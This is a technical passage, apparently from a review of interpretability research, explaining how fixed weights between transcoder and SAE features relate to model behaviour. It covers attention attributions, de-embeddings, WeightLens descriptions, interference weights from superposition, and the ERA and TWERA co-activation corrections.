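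Dunefsky and colleagues avoid the problem by treating the attention pattern on each prompt as given. They list this as a limitation but argue that OV weights are still very informative, since they describe what information a head moves from a position once it attends there. That is reasonable for studying what information moves, but it helps much less in explaining why a head attends where it does, such as when a model answers a multiple-choice question by attending to the right option and copying its letter.

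### What Anthropic's attention update added

Attribution graphs had the same gap. When a text mentions Aunt Sally and later ends with "Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sally". Ameisen and colleagues found that the graph for this prompt connected "Sally" features directly to the output "Sally". This connection is correct, but it doesn't explain why any attention head attended to "Sally" rather than another word.

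In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) added the missing step by calculating how much each head contributed to each edge in a graph, then listing the pairs of features that raised or lowered each head's score. In the Sally example, the important heads gave high scores to name tokens in general, and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. To test this, the researchers removed the aunt-or-uncle-name features on "Sally" from the QK calculation of roughly 3–10% of heads, leaving what those heads copied unchanged. The model then predicted generic aunt names instead of "Sally".

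Distant features are connected by a huge number of routes, so Kamath and colleagues described the residual stream with SAE features at every layer, which means each edge crosses only one attention layer. They chose SAEs because the alternatives they tried, which kept transcoder-like components, accumulated larger errors. Their method explains attention better partly by giving up fixed weights elsewhere. Effects through the MLPs are no longer linear, and the connection between two features again depends on the prompt, which is the problem that transcoders solved.

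Its case studies are also per prompt. Each listed interaction is a fixed QK weight multiplied by two activations from one text. Its closest result to a global finding concerns two groups of heads that help the model judge whether a statement is correct. When the model answers whether a banana is yellow, "concordance" heads attend from the colour to "banana", but when the colour is red, "discordance" heads do so instead. Swapping the colour features in the query input of these heads changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". The same heads behaved similarly on sums such as $18+5=23$. Kamath and colleagues also found that the interactions between features in the QK matrices skew positive for concordance heads and negative for discordance heads. This skew is a property of the weights, so it holds for any prompt, but it is too coarse to predict where a head will attend in a new text.

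A later Anthropic tool shows that generalising from single prompts is risky. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) studied a head in Claude 3.5 Haiku that connects the two tokens of a year, such as "1" and "776". On individual examples, the QK attributions paired a feature for "1" with a feature for the three-digit ending, which suggested that the head would connect the tokens of every year from 1000 to 1999. Testing each year showed that the head attended strongly only up to 1986, a cutoff that the attributions had not indicated.

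Luger and colleagues also compared features by how a head's fixed matrices transform them. For a head that selects answers to multiple-choice questions, they projected a "correct answer" feature through the key matrix and looked for other features that ended up nearby. They found features marking other kinds of relevant content, which are almost perpendicular to the original in the residual stream. This suggests that the head has one general function, which no single prompt could have shown because the features are active in different texts. The researchers call this their best guess, since they examined only a handful of cases.

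They had more success with a head that attends from a place to something that doesn't belong with it. Its query vector for a country points away from its key vectors for cities in that country (average cosine similarity $-0.47$) and is almost unrelated to its key vectors for cities elsewhere ($+0.01$). In 98% of 185 sentences that listed four cities from a country and one foreign city, the country attended most to the foreign city. This rule predicts attention on new sentences, but the researchers derived the vectors from short template prompts rather than from weights alone, and on ordinary text the rule explained only part of what the head does with places.

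Learning new features might reduce the number of pairs. Jermyn and colleagues propose training separate query and key features for a head so that each query feature interacts with only one key feature. A thousand of each would then need a thousand connections instead of a million. Because of the softmax, the attention to each position would still depend on the scores of the other positions.

### How the newline feature decides when to fire

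The tiny transformer in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* is about the easiest case for a complete account, because it has one attention layer and therefore no routes through several heads. Apart from a constant bias, its newline feature has four inputs:

- the current token, directly
- the current position, directly
- the positions that the heads attend to, through OV
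- the tokens that the heads attend to, through OV

The researchers compared the two position inputs at every position in 271 texts and found that they cancel. The sample comprised the 31 texts with the feature's highest activations, 120 others in which it was active and 120 chosen at random. The inputs fell close to a straight line with a slope of $-0.993$ ($r^2=0.912$), so when the direct input rose by 1, the input through attention fell by about 1 on average.

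This cancellation isn't visible in the direct weights. The OV weights might suggest it, but how much position information arrives through attention also depends on where the heads attend, so the researchers had to run the model to establish the cancellation.

Newlines and other whitespace tokens attend to similar pieces of code, such as "public" and a closing bracket with a semicolon, so the direct weight of the current token is needed to distinguish newlines from other whitespace.

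As an invented example, suppose the feature needs a total input of 10, and the two position inputs together always supply 2. Attention to the surrounding code must then supply at least 7.5 at a newline with a direct weight of 0.5, and at least 12 at a tab with a direct weight of $-4$. If the code supplies 9 in both places, the feature fires on the newline and stays off on the tab. The negative weight matters most where the feature is silent. The negative whitespace weights and the small newline weight ranked highest by their effect on the model's predictions.

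A map of residual-direct weights would therefore show the position weights with nothing to cancel them, and it would omit the code tokens that activate the feature. Adding the OV weights would include those tokens, but the map still wouldn't show when the heads attend to them. In any transformer, a map of residual-direct weights alone can't show how one word changes the model's processing of a later one.

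## What can be learned from a feature's fixed links to input tokens and output words?

Even at a single token position, a weight between two features is hard to interpret if nobody knows what either feature responds to. A weight between a feature and a token is easier to interpret because people can read the token. Such weights exist at both ends of the network, since the model takes tokens as input and outputs a score for each token in its vocabulary.

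Links to input tokens have another advantage over links between features. When a token is present, its embedding enters the residual stream once, at full strength, whereas a source feature's activation varies from text to text.

### Two lists of tokens for every feature

Dunefsky and colleagues call the list of direct effects that tokens have on a feature its de-embedding. If $W_E$ is the embedding matrix, with one column per token, the de-embedding of a feature with encoder $e_t$ is

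$$W_E^{\top} e_t .$$

Each entry of a feature's de-embedding is the inner product of one token's embedding with the feature's encoder. Suppose a model has only three tokens, "kowski", "Smith" and "the", with embeddings $(2,-1,0)$, $(1,1,2)$ and $(0,2,0)$. For the encoder $(1,-1,0.5)$ from earlier examples, the de-embedding is $(3,1,-2)$. Before normalisation, "kowski" adds 3 to the feature's pre-activation, "Smith" adds 1 and "the" subtracts 2.

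Among GPT-2 small's roughly 50,000 tokens, "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski" had the highest scores for one feature in the model's first transcoder. Dunefsky and colleagues took this to mean that the feature generally fires on Polish surnames. The list fits a slightly broader label, since "chenko" is a typical ending of Ukrainian surnames and "oglu" of Turkish ones.

The second list runs from the feature to the output. If $W_U$ is the unembedding matrix, which converts the final vector into logits, the output weights of a feature with decoder $d_s$ are

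$$W_U^{\top} d_s .$$

For a CLT, $d_s$ is the sum of all the feature's decoder vectors. Multiplying the output weights by the feature's activation gives its direct effect on every logit, apart from the rescaling by the final normalisation, which doesn't change which tokens the feature promotes most. The ranking of tokens in a de-embedding is less reliable, because each entry concerns a different input token and each input has its own normalisation divisor.

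Researchers used the output weights of SAE features, under the name "logit lens", before transcoders became common. *Understanding SAE Features with the Logit Lens* (Bloom and Lin, 2024) describes each feature by the standard deviation, skewness and kurtosis of its output weights. A feature that strongly promotes a handful of tokens has a long positive tail. *FADE* (2025) uses the ten words with the highest output weights as a baseline description that takes little compute. When Hanna and Ameisen label transcoder features by hand, they look at the tokens with the highest and lowest output weights alongside the texts that activate the feature most.

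The two lists are most useful together. In layer 10 of GPT-2 small, some features help the model continue "The war lasted from 1737 to 17" with a later year. Dunefsky and colleagues plotted both lists for three of these features, for every two-digit token. Each feature had its highest de-embedding scores for certain years, and it promoted the years after them and suppressed the years before. This suggests that each feature follows a simple rule, detecting a year in some range and making later years more likely.

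### What the lists predict

The text that activates a feature can be quite different from the words it promotes. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature that activates mainly in sentences about business and financial competition but promotes words related to war. Together, the inputs and outputs suggest phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war". Someone who saw only the output weights might expect the feature to activate on military history.

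Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested how much this matters by generating two kinds of description for the same features, one from the tokens with the highest and lowest output weights and the other from the texts that activated the feature most. A description passed the input test if example sentences written from it activated the feature more than unrelated sentences did. It passed the output test if a judge model could use it to identify which of three text samples was generated with the feature amplified. For SAE features of MLP outputs in Llama-3.1 8B, 20% of the output-weight descriptions passed the input test, compared with 56% of the text-based ones. The two kinds did about equally well on the output test, at 48% and 50%, compared with 33% for guessing. The output-weight descriptions did clearly better on the output test for some other sets of features, though they were weaker in early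 layers.

A direct way to check a feature's output weights is to remove the feature. Liu and Deng removed SAE features whose top-ranked output tokens formed a coherent group, using a text that strongly activated each feature, and measured the change in the logit of its top-ranked token. Across 16 layers of Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, the median change ranged from 0.8 to 7.1. Removing a control feature with a decoder vector of equal length but no coherent group of top tokens changed the same logit by between 0.02 and 0.13. This is a weak comparison, because nothing in the control feature's weights predicts an effect on that token. But removing the coherent features also changed the model's whole output distribution much more than removing the controls did. The top-ranked token does seem to be one that the feature influences, at least in texts where the feature is strongly active.

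Fixed weights can also help find inputs that activate a feature but are missing from a dataset. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took 1,850 SAE features in Gemma-2 2B that a public database listed as never active. They built prompts from the tokens in each feature's output weights and from the tokens whose logits changed most when they amplified the feature. These prompts activated 62% of the residual-stream features but only 9% of the MLP-output features. In most successful cases, a single token after the start-of-text marker was enough. Each feature had about 1,600 candidate prompts, so the token lists narrowed the search but did not identify the trigger outright.

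### How WeightLens builds a description

WeightLens, which Elena Golimblevskaia and colleagues introduced in *Circuit Insights*, turns these lists into descriptions of transcoder features without a text dataset or a second language model to write the explanation. Existing methods usually need both. WeightLens works through the layers from first to last, and for each feature it takes four steps:

1. It computes the de-embedding and the output weights and keeps the outliers in each. An entry's z-score is its distance above the list's average, measured in standard deviations. The threshold is 4 for GPT-2 small and 4.5 for Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B.
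2. It computes the virtual weights from all the features in each earlier layer and keeps those with a z-score above 3. The tokens that describe these earlier features become further candidates for describing the new one.
3. It runs the model on the candidate tokens and keeps only those that activate the feature.
4. It lemmatises the remaining tokens, which means reducing inflected forms such as "preparing" to a dictionary form such as "prepare".

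The output tokens can go into the description too, but this is optional because WeightLens has no check for them.

The second step matters because a later feature may respond to a token without getting input directly from its embedding. One feature in layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B activates on variants of the word "all", but the highest-scoring tokens in its de-embedding are "Penh", "Gaulle" and "Permanente", none of which activates it. It has an extremely strong virtual weight from a layer-18 feature whose top de-embedding tokens are "All", "all" and "ALL", so the description of the layer-18 feature can also be applied to the layer-20 feature. An attribution graph for one sentence containing "all" includes the same link.

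Dunefsky and colleagues had used the same idea by hand while trying to interpret features without seeing any text. They found a layer-6 feature in GPT-2 small with strong virtual weights from two first-layer features. The top tokens in one feature's de-embedding were surname endings such as "kowski" and "chenko", and those in the other's were surnames such as "Burnett", "Hawkins" and "Johnston".

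### The two assumptions

Golimblevskaia and colleagues state two assumptions behind the method. First, a fixed weight reflects a meaningful relationship only if it is much larger than the others. Second, if the weights strongly support a token and the token reflects what the feature does, the feature should activate on that token in any context or none.

Being an outlier is weak evidence by itself. If the 50,000 entries of a de-embedding were normally distributed noise, one or two would still have a z-score above 4. The method therefore depends heavily on its third step, in which the model processes each candidate token. Because of this step, WeightLens's descriptions aren't input-invariant in the sense that a virtual weight is, even though the method needs no dataset.

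The check also shows only that the feature fires when the token appears by itself. The second assumption is that the feature fires on the token in every sentence, which nobody could test by running the model.

The filtering is still useful. A layer-21 feature in Gemma-2-2B responds mainly to insects that live on plants, especially larvae. One of its strongest incoming weights comes from a feature for questions and FAQ pages, and the filtering removes the tokens inherited from that feature. Without filtering, such mistakes would accumulate, since each layer inherits descriptions from the ones before it.

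But the check also removes tokens that may belong in the description. Neuronpedia, a public website that catalogues features, describes one layer-3 feature as responding to Python code that uses the plotting library matplotlib. WeightLens finds the token "receptor", which activates the feature and often appears in its most strongly activating texts. The feature also has a strong incoming weight from a layer-2 feature for "plots" and "plotted", which fits the matplotlib description. Those words don't activate the layer-3 feature when they appear alone, so WeightLens discards them and produces a description that is correct but leaves out the plotting code.

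### How good are the descriptions?

Golimblevskaia and colleagues scored descriptions of about 250 features per layer with FADE, an evaluation framework that several of them had helped to build. It gives four scores, with 1 as the best:

- Clarity measures whether text written from the description activates the feature more strongly than ordinary text does.
- Responsiveness measures whether the feature is more active on natural text that a judge model considers related to the description.
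- Purity measures whether the feature is active only on such text, or on other things as well.
- Faithfulness measures whether amplifying or removing the feature changes how often the described concept appears in the model's output.

The table compares WeightLens with two methods based on activating texts: Neuronpedia's descriptions and MaxAct*, which searched 2.3 billion tokens for examples. It averages the scores over ten layers of Gemma-2-2B.

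| Score | WeightLens | Neuronpedia | MaxAct* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity | 0.63 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Responsiveness | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Purity | 0.54 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| Faithfulness | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

WeightLens scores highest on clarity, but part of this lead follows from how the method works. A judge can easily write a sentence containing "receptor", and WeightLens has already confirmed that "receptor" activates the feature. WeightLens is also scored only on features it can describe, which favours those that respond to particular words. Descriptions based on activating texts tend to be too broad, so text written from them more often fails to activate the feature.

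Purity is lower for the opposite reason. A list of tokens that activate the feature on their own leaves out whatever the feature detects through context, as in the matplotlib case. The gap was widest in layer 10, where WeightLens scored 0.29 and the other two methods scored 0.54 and 0.55.

Faithfulness was close to zero for every method. Golimblevskaia and colleagues suggest that changing a single transcoder feature has little visible effect because each feature adds little to the residual stream, and other features and layers add similar content. They propose testing whole circuits instead. Liu and Deng's larger effects don't contradict this, because they concern SAE features and the logit of one chosen token, not how often a concept appears in generated text. Adding output tokens to the WeightLens descriptions lowered average clarity to 0.56 and left faithfulness at 0.04.

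### Which features can be described this way?

WeightLens found validated descriptions for 58.8% of features in GPT-2 small, 32.7% in Gemma-2-2B and 25.4% in Llama-3.2-1B. That leaves between two-thirds and three-quarters of features in the two newer models without one. These percentages would change with the z-score thresholds. Liu and Deng's estimate of how many SAE features in Gemma-2-9B have coherent output weights also varied, from 10% to 50%, depending on how strict they made their criteria. They counted a feature as coherent if its top tokens were spelled alike and had similar embeddings, and if its scores were concentrated on a few tokens.

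Neuronpedia's descriptions also scored worse on the features that WeightLens left without a description, so these features seem harder to describe with either method.

Features that respond reliably to particular tokens are most common in early layers. When the first MLP reads the stream, only one attention layer has added to the token's embedding, so the embedding makes up much of its features' input. By layer 20, the embedding is only a small part of the stream, and earlier features have converted the token into other directions that later features can read, as with "all". A later feature's de-embedding can therefore be full of irrelevant tokens even when the feature responds to a single word.

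In Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, the share of features with validated descriptions drops sharply in the middle layers. Gemma's layer 12 is the hardest to interpret from weights, although only about six of its features are active on a typical token. Most of them respond to very specific contexts. One is active on things the text has already mentioned or refers to with words such as "this" or "the former". No single token can meet that condition, so the check fails whatever the candidates are.

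GPT-2 small has no such drop. Golimblevskaia and colleagues suggest that rotary position embeddings, which Gemma and Llama use and GPT-2 doesn't, may cause the drop. They did not test this, and the three models differ in many other ways.

Token-based descriptions become more common again in the late layers, though less common than in the earliest ones. In Gemma's layer 21, many features link a token to a likely next word, as in "apologize for" or "will be". These features are closely related in meaning to both input tokens and output words, even though 21 layers separate them from the input.

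Liu and Deng's study of SAE features helps explain the recovery. In Llama-3.1-8B, coherent de-embeddings were common in the first layers and almost absent after the first third of the network. The share of features with coherent output weights rose from near zero in the early layers to more than half in the last. In Gemma 2, de-embeddings and output weights were both most often coherent at the two ends of the network and least often in the middle. Gemma 2 uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, while Llama-3.1-8B has separate ones.

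Sharing one matrix between input and output creates an ambiguity in late layers, because the direction that represents "for" as an input also makes the model output "for". If a late feature has a high de-embedding score for "for", the score can't show whether the feature responds to the word itself or to the model being about to write it. WeightLens can partly distinguish the two, because its check presents the token as an input.

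Following indirect effects as well can describe more features. *Query Lens* combines the encoder and decoder sides of a feature and includes what happens after later parts of the model process its output. It finds coherent groups of tokens for features that the logit lens leaves uninterpretable. A list of vocabulary tokens still can't naturally express some features, because their meaning isn't a word. Gur-Arieh and colleagues give the example of features that track position in the text.

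## Why do features that never occur together have large weights between them?

One of the strongest weights into the plant-insect feature in Gemma-2-2B comes from a feature for questions and FAQ pages. This connection probably isn't useful to the model. The weight may be large only because both features share the residual stream with hundreds of thousands of others. Researchers call a weight an interference weight if it is irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour and exists because the stream has too few dimensions to keep all the features apart.

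### More weights than the stream can set separately

If each of Gemma-2-2B's 26 layers has a transcoder with 16,384 features, there are about 87 billion virtual weights, one for every pair of features in different layers. But the residual stream has only 2,304 dimensions, so the encoder and decoder vectors that determine these weights contain fewer than 2 billion numbers. Training can't give every weight its best value, because adjusting a feature's decoder vector to strengthen one connection also changes that feature's weights to almost every other feature in later layers.

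Chris Olah called this weight superposition in a research update that Anthropic published in May 2023. Olah imagines a network with a separate ideal weight $W^*_{ij}$ from each source feature $j$ to each target feature $i$. If the network has to squeeze the features into fewer dimensions, it has to squeeze the ideal weights too. With unit vectors $u_j$ for the sources and $v_i$ for the targets, the compressed weight matrix is roughly

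$$W \approx \sum_{i,j} W^*_{ij}\, v_i u_j^{\top},$$

and the weight we then observe from source $l$ to target $k$ is

$$v_k^{\top} W u_l \approx \sum_{i,j} W^*_{ij}\,(v_k\cdot v_i)(u_j\cdot u_l).$$

If the sources were all perpendicular to one another, and the targets were too, only the pair's own term would remain, and the observed weight would equal the ideal one. Otherwise, each ideal weight also adds to the observed weights of other pairs, in proportion to how much the pairs' sources overlap with each other and how much their targets do.

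Suppose the only ideal weight is 10, from a chess feature to a checkmate feature. If a recipe feature has an inner product of 0.3 with the chess feature, its observed weight onto the checkmate feature is 3, even though the weight serves no purpose in text about recipes. The recipe feature also has a weight of $10\times0.3\times0.2=0.6$ onto any target whose inner product with the checkmate feature is 0.2.

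### How many large weights does chance produce?

The inner product of two random unit vectors in $n$ dimensions has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{n}$. In 2,304 dimensions, the standard deviation is $1/48$, or about 0.021. Two such vectors are therefore usually close to perpendicular, but almost never exactly perpendicular.

There are so many pairs of features that some would have large weights by chance. A feature in Gemma's last layer has about 400,000 features upstream of it. If their directions were random, about 25 of them would have weights more than four standard deviations from zero, and the one with the largest weight would have a cosine of around 0.1 with the target's encoder. Across all 87 billion weights, about 5.5 million would be more than four standard deviations from zero. These figures follow from the normal distribution; no paper reports them.

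About 22 of the 16,384 features in a layer would pass WeightLens's cut-off for upstream features, a z-score of 3, by chance alone. A target with 20 earlier layers would have about 440 such features.

A real connection with a cosine of 0.3 would be easy to spot, at 14 standard deviations from the mean, but one with a cosine of 0.08 could not be distinguished from accidental ones. Raw weights are even harder to compare because they also depend on the lengths of the two vectors, so a feature with a long decoder vector has larger weights to every feature it connects to.

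Could training find a tidier arrangement? There is a limit to how much it could help. Shi and colleagues give a classical lower bound on the total overlap among $d$ unit vectors in $m$ dimensions:

$$\sum_{i\neq j}\langle w_i,w_j\rangle^2 \;\ge\; \frac{d(d-m)}{m}.$$

For 400,000 vectors in 2,304 dimensions, the root-mean-square overlap can be at most 0.3% below its random level. This bound applies within one set of vectors, but a virtual weight connects a decoder to an encoder. If either the decoders or the encoders are spread evenly over all $m$ dimensions, the mean squared overlap between the two sets is exactly $1/m$, however the other set is arranged. So unless features leave parts of the residual stream nearly empty, training can't reduce the total overlap much. It can still shift overlap from pairs where it causes errors to pairs where it doesn't.

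### What training changes

Whether an overlap causes errors depends on which features are active together. Shi and colleagues give the example of three features in a plane, 120° apart. Each pair has an inner product of $-0.5$, which is large. If only one feature is active, it pushes the readings of the other two below zero, a ReLU sets them to zero, and the network recovers all three values exactly. If all three are equally active, their vectors sum to zero, so the network can't distinguish this input from one with no active features. Training therefore pushes features apart strongly if they occur together and only weakly if they don't.

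Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, saw a sign of this in a small network. They gave it two sets of 100 features. Each input had two random active features, both from the same set, so features from different sets never occurred together. The weights between the sets varied more than the weights within each set, and some of the weights between sets were very large and negative.

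SAEs show something similar on activations from a real language model, Pythia-160M. Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, scored each pair of SAE features by

$$I_{ij} = (d_i\cdot d_j)\;\mathbb{E}[z_i z_j],$$

the overlap of their decoders multiplied by the average product of their activations. A pair that never co-activates scores zero, however closely its directions align. In SAEs whose encoders and decoders had to use the same vectors, the total squared overlap rose during training, while the total squared score fell from its peak. The features were moving apart where they occurred together, even as the dictionary as a whole became more crowded.

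In SAEs that, like transcoders, have separate encoders and decoders, Costa and Tolooshams found that features which were often strongly active together kept overlapping decoders, but the inner product of one feature's encoder with the other's decoder stayed near zero. A virtual weight is the same kind of product. The comparison is limited, though, because an SAE's features all belong to one layer, where input from one feature to another mostly interferes. Between layers, a later feature often needs input from an earlier one.

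Overlap between features can also be useful, although Olah's 2023 note suggested that it always seemed harmful. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to compress a record of which of 10,000 common words appear in a stretch of Wikipedia text. Words that tend to occur together ended up with overlapping directions, and the network used the overlap as evidence of which words were present. For 81% of the test samples containing "Beatles", it reconstructed the word better from the full list of words than from "Beatles" alone. When related words appeared without "Beatles", a negative bias and the ReLU limited false positives.

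The chance calculation may underestimate the number of large weights between features that never occur together, because training does little to keep those weights small. It also treats every alignment as an accident, but the network may have learned the alignments between features that often occur together. Telling real connections from interference therefore requires data on which features occur together.

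### Large weights that nothing uses

Ameisen and colleagues studied an 18-layer research model in which one feature makes the model more likely to write the name of a game. When they listed this feature's largest positive and negative virtual weights, a few of the connected features made sense, including another feature for naming games and one for ultimate frisbee. Many of the others were hard to interpret or had no clear relation to games. Reordering the connections with co-activation data brought many more sensible ones to the top, which suggests that the right connections were present in the raw weights but ranked below less meaningful ones.

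One feature could be unrepresentative, so Ameisen and colleagues repeated the analysis on 1,000 features, with an equal number from each layer. All of them were active on addition prompts and appeared in the pruned attribution graphs. The researchers computed every virtual weight into and out of each feature, and called a weight unused if the two features it connects were never active together in about 150 million tokens of the transcoder's training data.

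Most weights were small, and the smallest were very often unused. In many of the histogram's bins, fewer than 10% of the weights were used. More surprisingly, a significant proportion of the extremely large positive weights, beyond the 99.9999th percentile, were also unused.

Ameisen and colleagues give two reasons for caution:

- Even 150 million tokens might leave out the rare texts in which a connection matters.
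- A strong negative weight might itself be what prevents co-activation. If a "French text" feature reliably switches off an "English spelling" feature, the two will never be active together, and the weight between them will look unused precisely because it works.

For the second reason, the researchers would expect many large negative weights to be unused even without interference. The large positive weights are better evidence of interference, since a positive weight can only help its target fire. They regard the result as suggestive but not proof.

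The problem of rare texts is serious. Costa and Tolooshams found that the average rate of co-activation in their SAEs closely followed $k(k-1)/p(p-1)$, where $k$ is the number of features active on a token and $p$ is the number in use. The largest CLT for the 18-layer model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token. If this study used that CLT, an average pair would co-activate about 0.01 times in 150 million tokens. At least 99% of all pairs would then never co-activate in that sample, whatever their weights. The 1,000 features may well be more common than average, since they came from simple addition prompts, but for most pairs the absence of co-activation would still be weak evidence that a connection has no purpose.

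The dataset also contained only ordinary text. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) points out that an attacker can craft inputs that activate features in combinations that never occur in natural data.

### A toy model with a known answer

Nobody knows which connections should exist in a language model, so Olah and colleagues studied toy networks, where they could choose the connections themselves. Their note is informal, and they ask readers to treat everything in it as preliminary and low-confidence.

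Their starting point was the network that Elhage, Hume and colleagues used to study superposition. It compresses a list of features $x$ into fewer dimensions and then tries to restore it:

$$x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}Wx+b).$$

Olah and colleagues treat this network as a very simple circuit that should copy every feature to the output unchanged. The virtual weights are the entries of $U=W^{\top}W$. With 100 features, a perfect copying circuit would have a weight of 1 from each feature to itself and 0 for the other 9,900 weights. But the network has only 20 dimensions in the middle, so those 9,900 weights can't all be 0 while the other 100 are 1.

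Each feature was active on 2% of inputs. Olah and colleagues stopped training early because the result looked more like a real language model. They then measured how much the loss changed when they removed each weight. They also trained a second network from a different random seed and plotted its weights against those of the first. The real weights were clearly positive in both networks, while the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other. With longer training, the real weights agreed perfectly between the two networks. The interference weights became more structured but still didn't agree.

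Bricken and colleagues had seen a similar pattern in the weights from features to output tokens in small language models. This resemblance is the main evidence in the note that real models also have interference weights, and *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* later demonstrated some in a trained transformer. Checking which weights agree between two training runs might help to recognise the real ones, but for a large model this would require training the model twice and matching up the features.

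This first network makes the problem look too easy. If real weights were always larger than interference weights, researchers could just ignore the small ones. But for a feature that Bricken and colleagues found for base64, a way of writing data as text, the two kinds of weight overlapped in size. Olah and colleagues therefore built a second toy model with a harder target:

$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(Ax+v), \qquad y' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\mathrm{up}}W_{\mathrm{down}}x+b).$$

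The left-hand equation is the circuit to imitate, with every entry of $v$ set to $-0.1$. The right-hand equation is the network, which has to pass 128 features through 16 dimensions. The features form eight blocks of 16, with connections only inside blocks. About a tenth of the possible connections in each block exist, with strengths between 0 and 1, so roughly 200 of the network's 16,384 weights are real. This time, many real weights were no larger than the interference around them.

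### Two definitions of interference

There is more than one reasonable way to say which part of a network's weights is interference. Olah and colleagues concentrate on two definitions.

One splits every observed weight into an ideal weight plus interference. The ideal weights are, roughly, those that the network would learn if it had a separate adjustable number for each pair of features and didn't have to compress anything. The other definition looks at each observed weight as a whole and asks what happens to the loss, $L$, without it:

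$$\Delta L(U_{ij}) = L(\text{with } U_{ij}\text{ removed}) - L(\text{intact}).$$

A weight is real if removing it makes the loss clearly worse, and it is interference if the loss stays the same or improves.

The definitions can give different results. Suppose compression has shrunk a weight that should be 1 to 0.7. The 0.7 is a real weight of 1 plus $-0.3$ of interference under the ideal-weight definition. Under the loss definition, all of it is real, because the network does worse without it. Suppose instead that the ideal network would have a weight of 0.5 between two features but the compressed network has none. This is $-0.5$ of interference under the ideal-weight definition, but the loss definition gives no interference because there is no weight to remove.

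Neither definition is practical for a large model. The 30-million-feature CLT for Claude 3.5 Haiku has hundreds of trillions of feature pairs. The ideal-weight definition would require storing a number for each pair and training all of them on large amounts of data. The loss definition avoids the storage but needs a separate test for each weight. Olah and colleagues think either could work for a small sample of weights in a real model, and the results could be used to check methods that need less computation.

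They tried four measures that take less compute on the 128-feature network: the size of the raw weight, how often the two features are active together, and two estimates of the weight's average effect on its target. They counted a weight as real if removing it raised the loss by more than 0.0001, and checked how well each measure identified the real weights. The measures did much better when they were scored by how much of the total benefit to the loss they captured, rather than by how many real weights they found, so they evidently missed many real weights that hardly mattered. However, that total is the sum of the effects of removing weights one at a time, and removing many together could have a different effect.

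Another idea is to recover the ideal weights with compressed sensing, a set of methods for reconstructing a long list of mostly zero values from a smaller number of measurements. This might work if the network's weights were a sum of ideal weights, as in Olah's 2023 formula, but Olah and colleagues now doubt that they are. Suppose two features share one dimension, pointing in opposite directions, and the network has to double both. The formula adds the two ideal weights and gives 4, but a single weight of 2 would double both features.

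In *Matryoshka Attribution*, Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) independently reproduced the 128-feature network, although they had to keep $W_{\mathrm{down}}$ fixed during training to get the same behaviour reliably. They then used gradient descent to learn a score for each weight, so that the network would work as well as possible with only its highest-scoring weights, however many it kept. The learned scores identified the real connections in $A$ far better than any of the four measures that take little compute. Removing the lowest-scoring weights brought the loss below that of the complete network, so some of the interference had been increasing the loss. Learning 16,384 scores is easy, but in a large CLT this method would have the same storage problem as the ideal-weight definition, because it trains one score for every pair of features.

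## How do co-activation statistics correct the weights?

Training a separate score for every pair of features takes too much compute for a large transcoder, but counting which features are active together is feasible. In the 18-layer model's largest CLT, an average of 88 features are active on a token. At most 3,828 pairs co-activate on a token with that many active features, so a single pass over a dataset can keep a running total for every pair that occurs. Ameisen and colleagues multiply each virtual weight by a co-activation statistic, of which they give two versions.

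### ERA and TWERA

The simpler version is expected residual attribution (ERA). For a source feature $s$ and a target feature $t$ with virtual weight $V_{st}$, it is

$$\mathrm{ERA}_{st} = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}(z_t>0)\,z_s\big]\;V_{st}.$$

Here $z_s$ and $z_t$ are the source and target features' activations at the same token position. The indicator $\mathbf{1}(z_t>0)$ is 1 where the target is active and 0 elsewhere, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the mean over all tokens in the dataset. To calculate ERA, we add up the source's activation on the tokens where the target is active, divide by the total number of tokens and multiply by the weight.

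This is the same as averaging part of many attribution graphs. Imagine building a graph for each of the $N$ tokens in a dataset. If both features are active on token $i$, the residual-direct part of the edge between them is $z_s(i)\,V_{st}$. If the source is inactive, it contributes nothing. If the target is inactive, the graph has no node for it and therefore no edge. The average is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\big(z_t(i)>0\big)\,z_s(i)\,V_{st} = \mathrm{ERA}_{st}.$$

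The virtual weight can be factored out of the sum because it is the same on every token. The equality is exact only in a model without normalisation. In a model with normalisation, the edge in each graph is also divided by that token's normalisation divisor, which the formula for ERA leaves out.

ERA also omits effects that travel through attention. A source can have an ERA of 0 and still drive the target from an earlier position, as the code tokens do for the newline feature. A similar average would work for a fixed weight through an attention head. It would use the sum of the source's activations at earlier positions, each multiplied by the head's attention to that position.

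Ameisen and colleagues credit ERA to Dunefsky and colleagues, and so does *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*. The 2024 paper supplies the product of an activation and a fixed weight, although neither the name nor the averaged formula appears in it. Ameisen and colleagues introduced the second version themselves. They noticed that a feature's weak activations often have little to do with its main meaning, so they gave more weight to tokens on which the target is strongly active. The result is target-weighted expected residual attribution (TWERA):

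$$\mathrm{TWERA}_{st} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[z_t\,z_s]}{\mathbb{E}[z_t]}\;V_{st}.$$

The fraction in TWERA is an average of the source's activation, weighted by the target's activation on each token. TWERA is therefore roughly the input the source supplies when the target is active, while ERA is the input it supplies per token across all text, including text where the target is inactive.

ERA and TWERA can rank sources differently. Suppose that, out of 1,000 tokens, a target feature has activation 1 on nine tokens, 11 on a tenth, and 0 on the rest. Two source features each have a weight of 0.5 onto it. The first has activation 4 only on the nine tokens where the target is weakly active, and the second has activation 4 only on the tenth. The first source has the higher ERA (0.018 against 0.002), but the second has the higher TWERA (1.1 against 0.9). If the target's weak activations are mostly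 noise, TWERA gives the better ranking.

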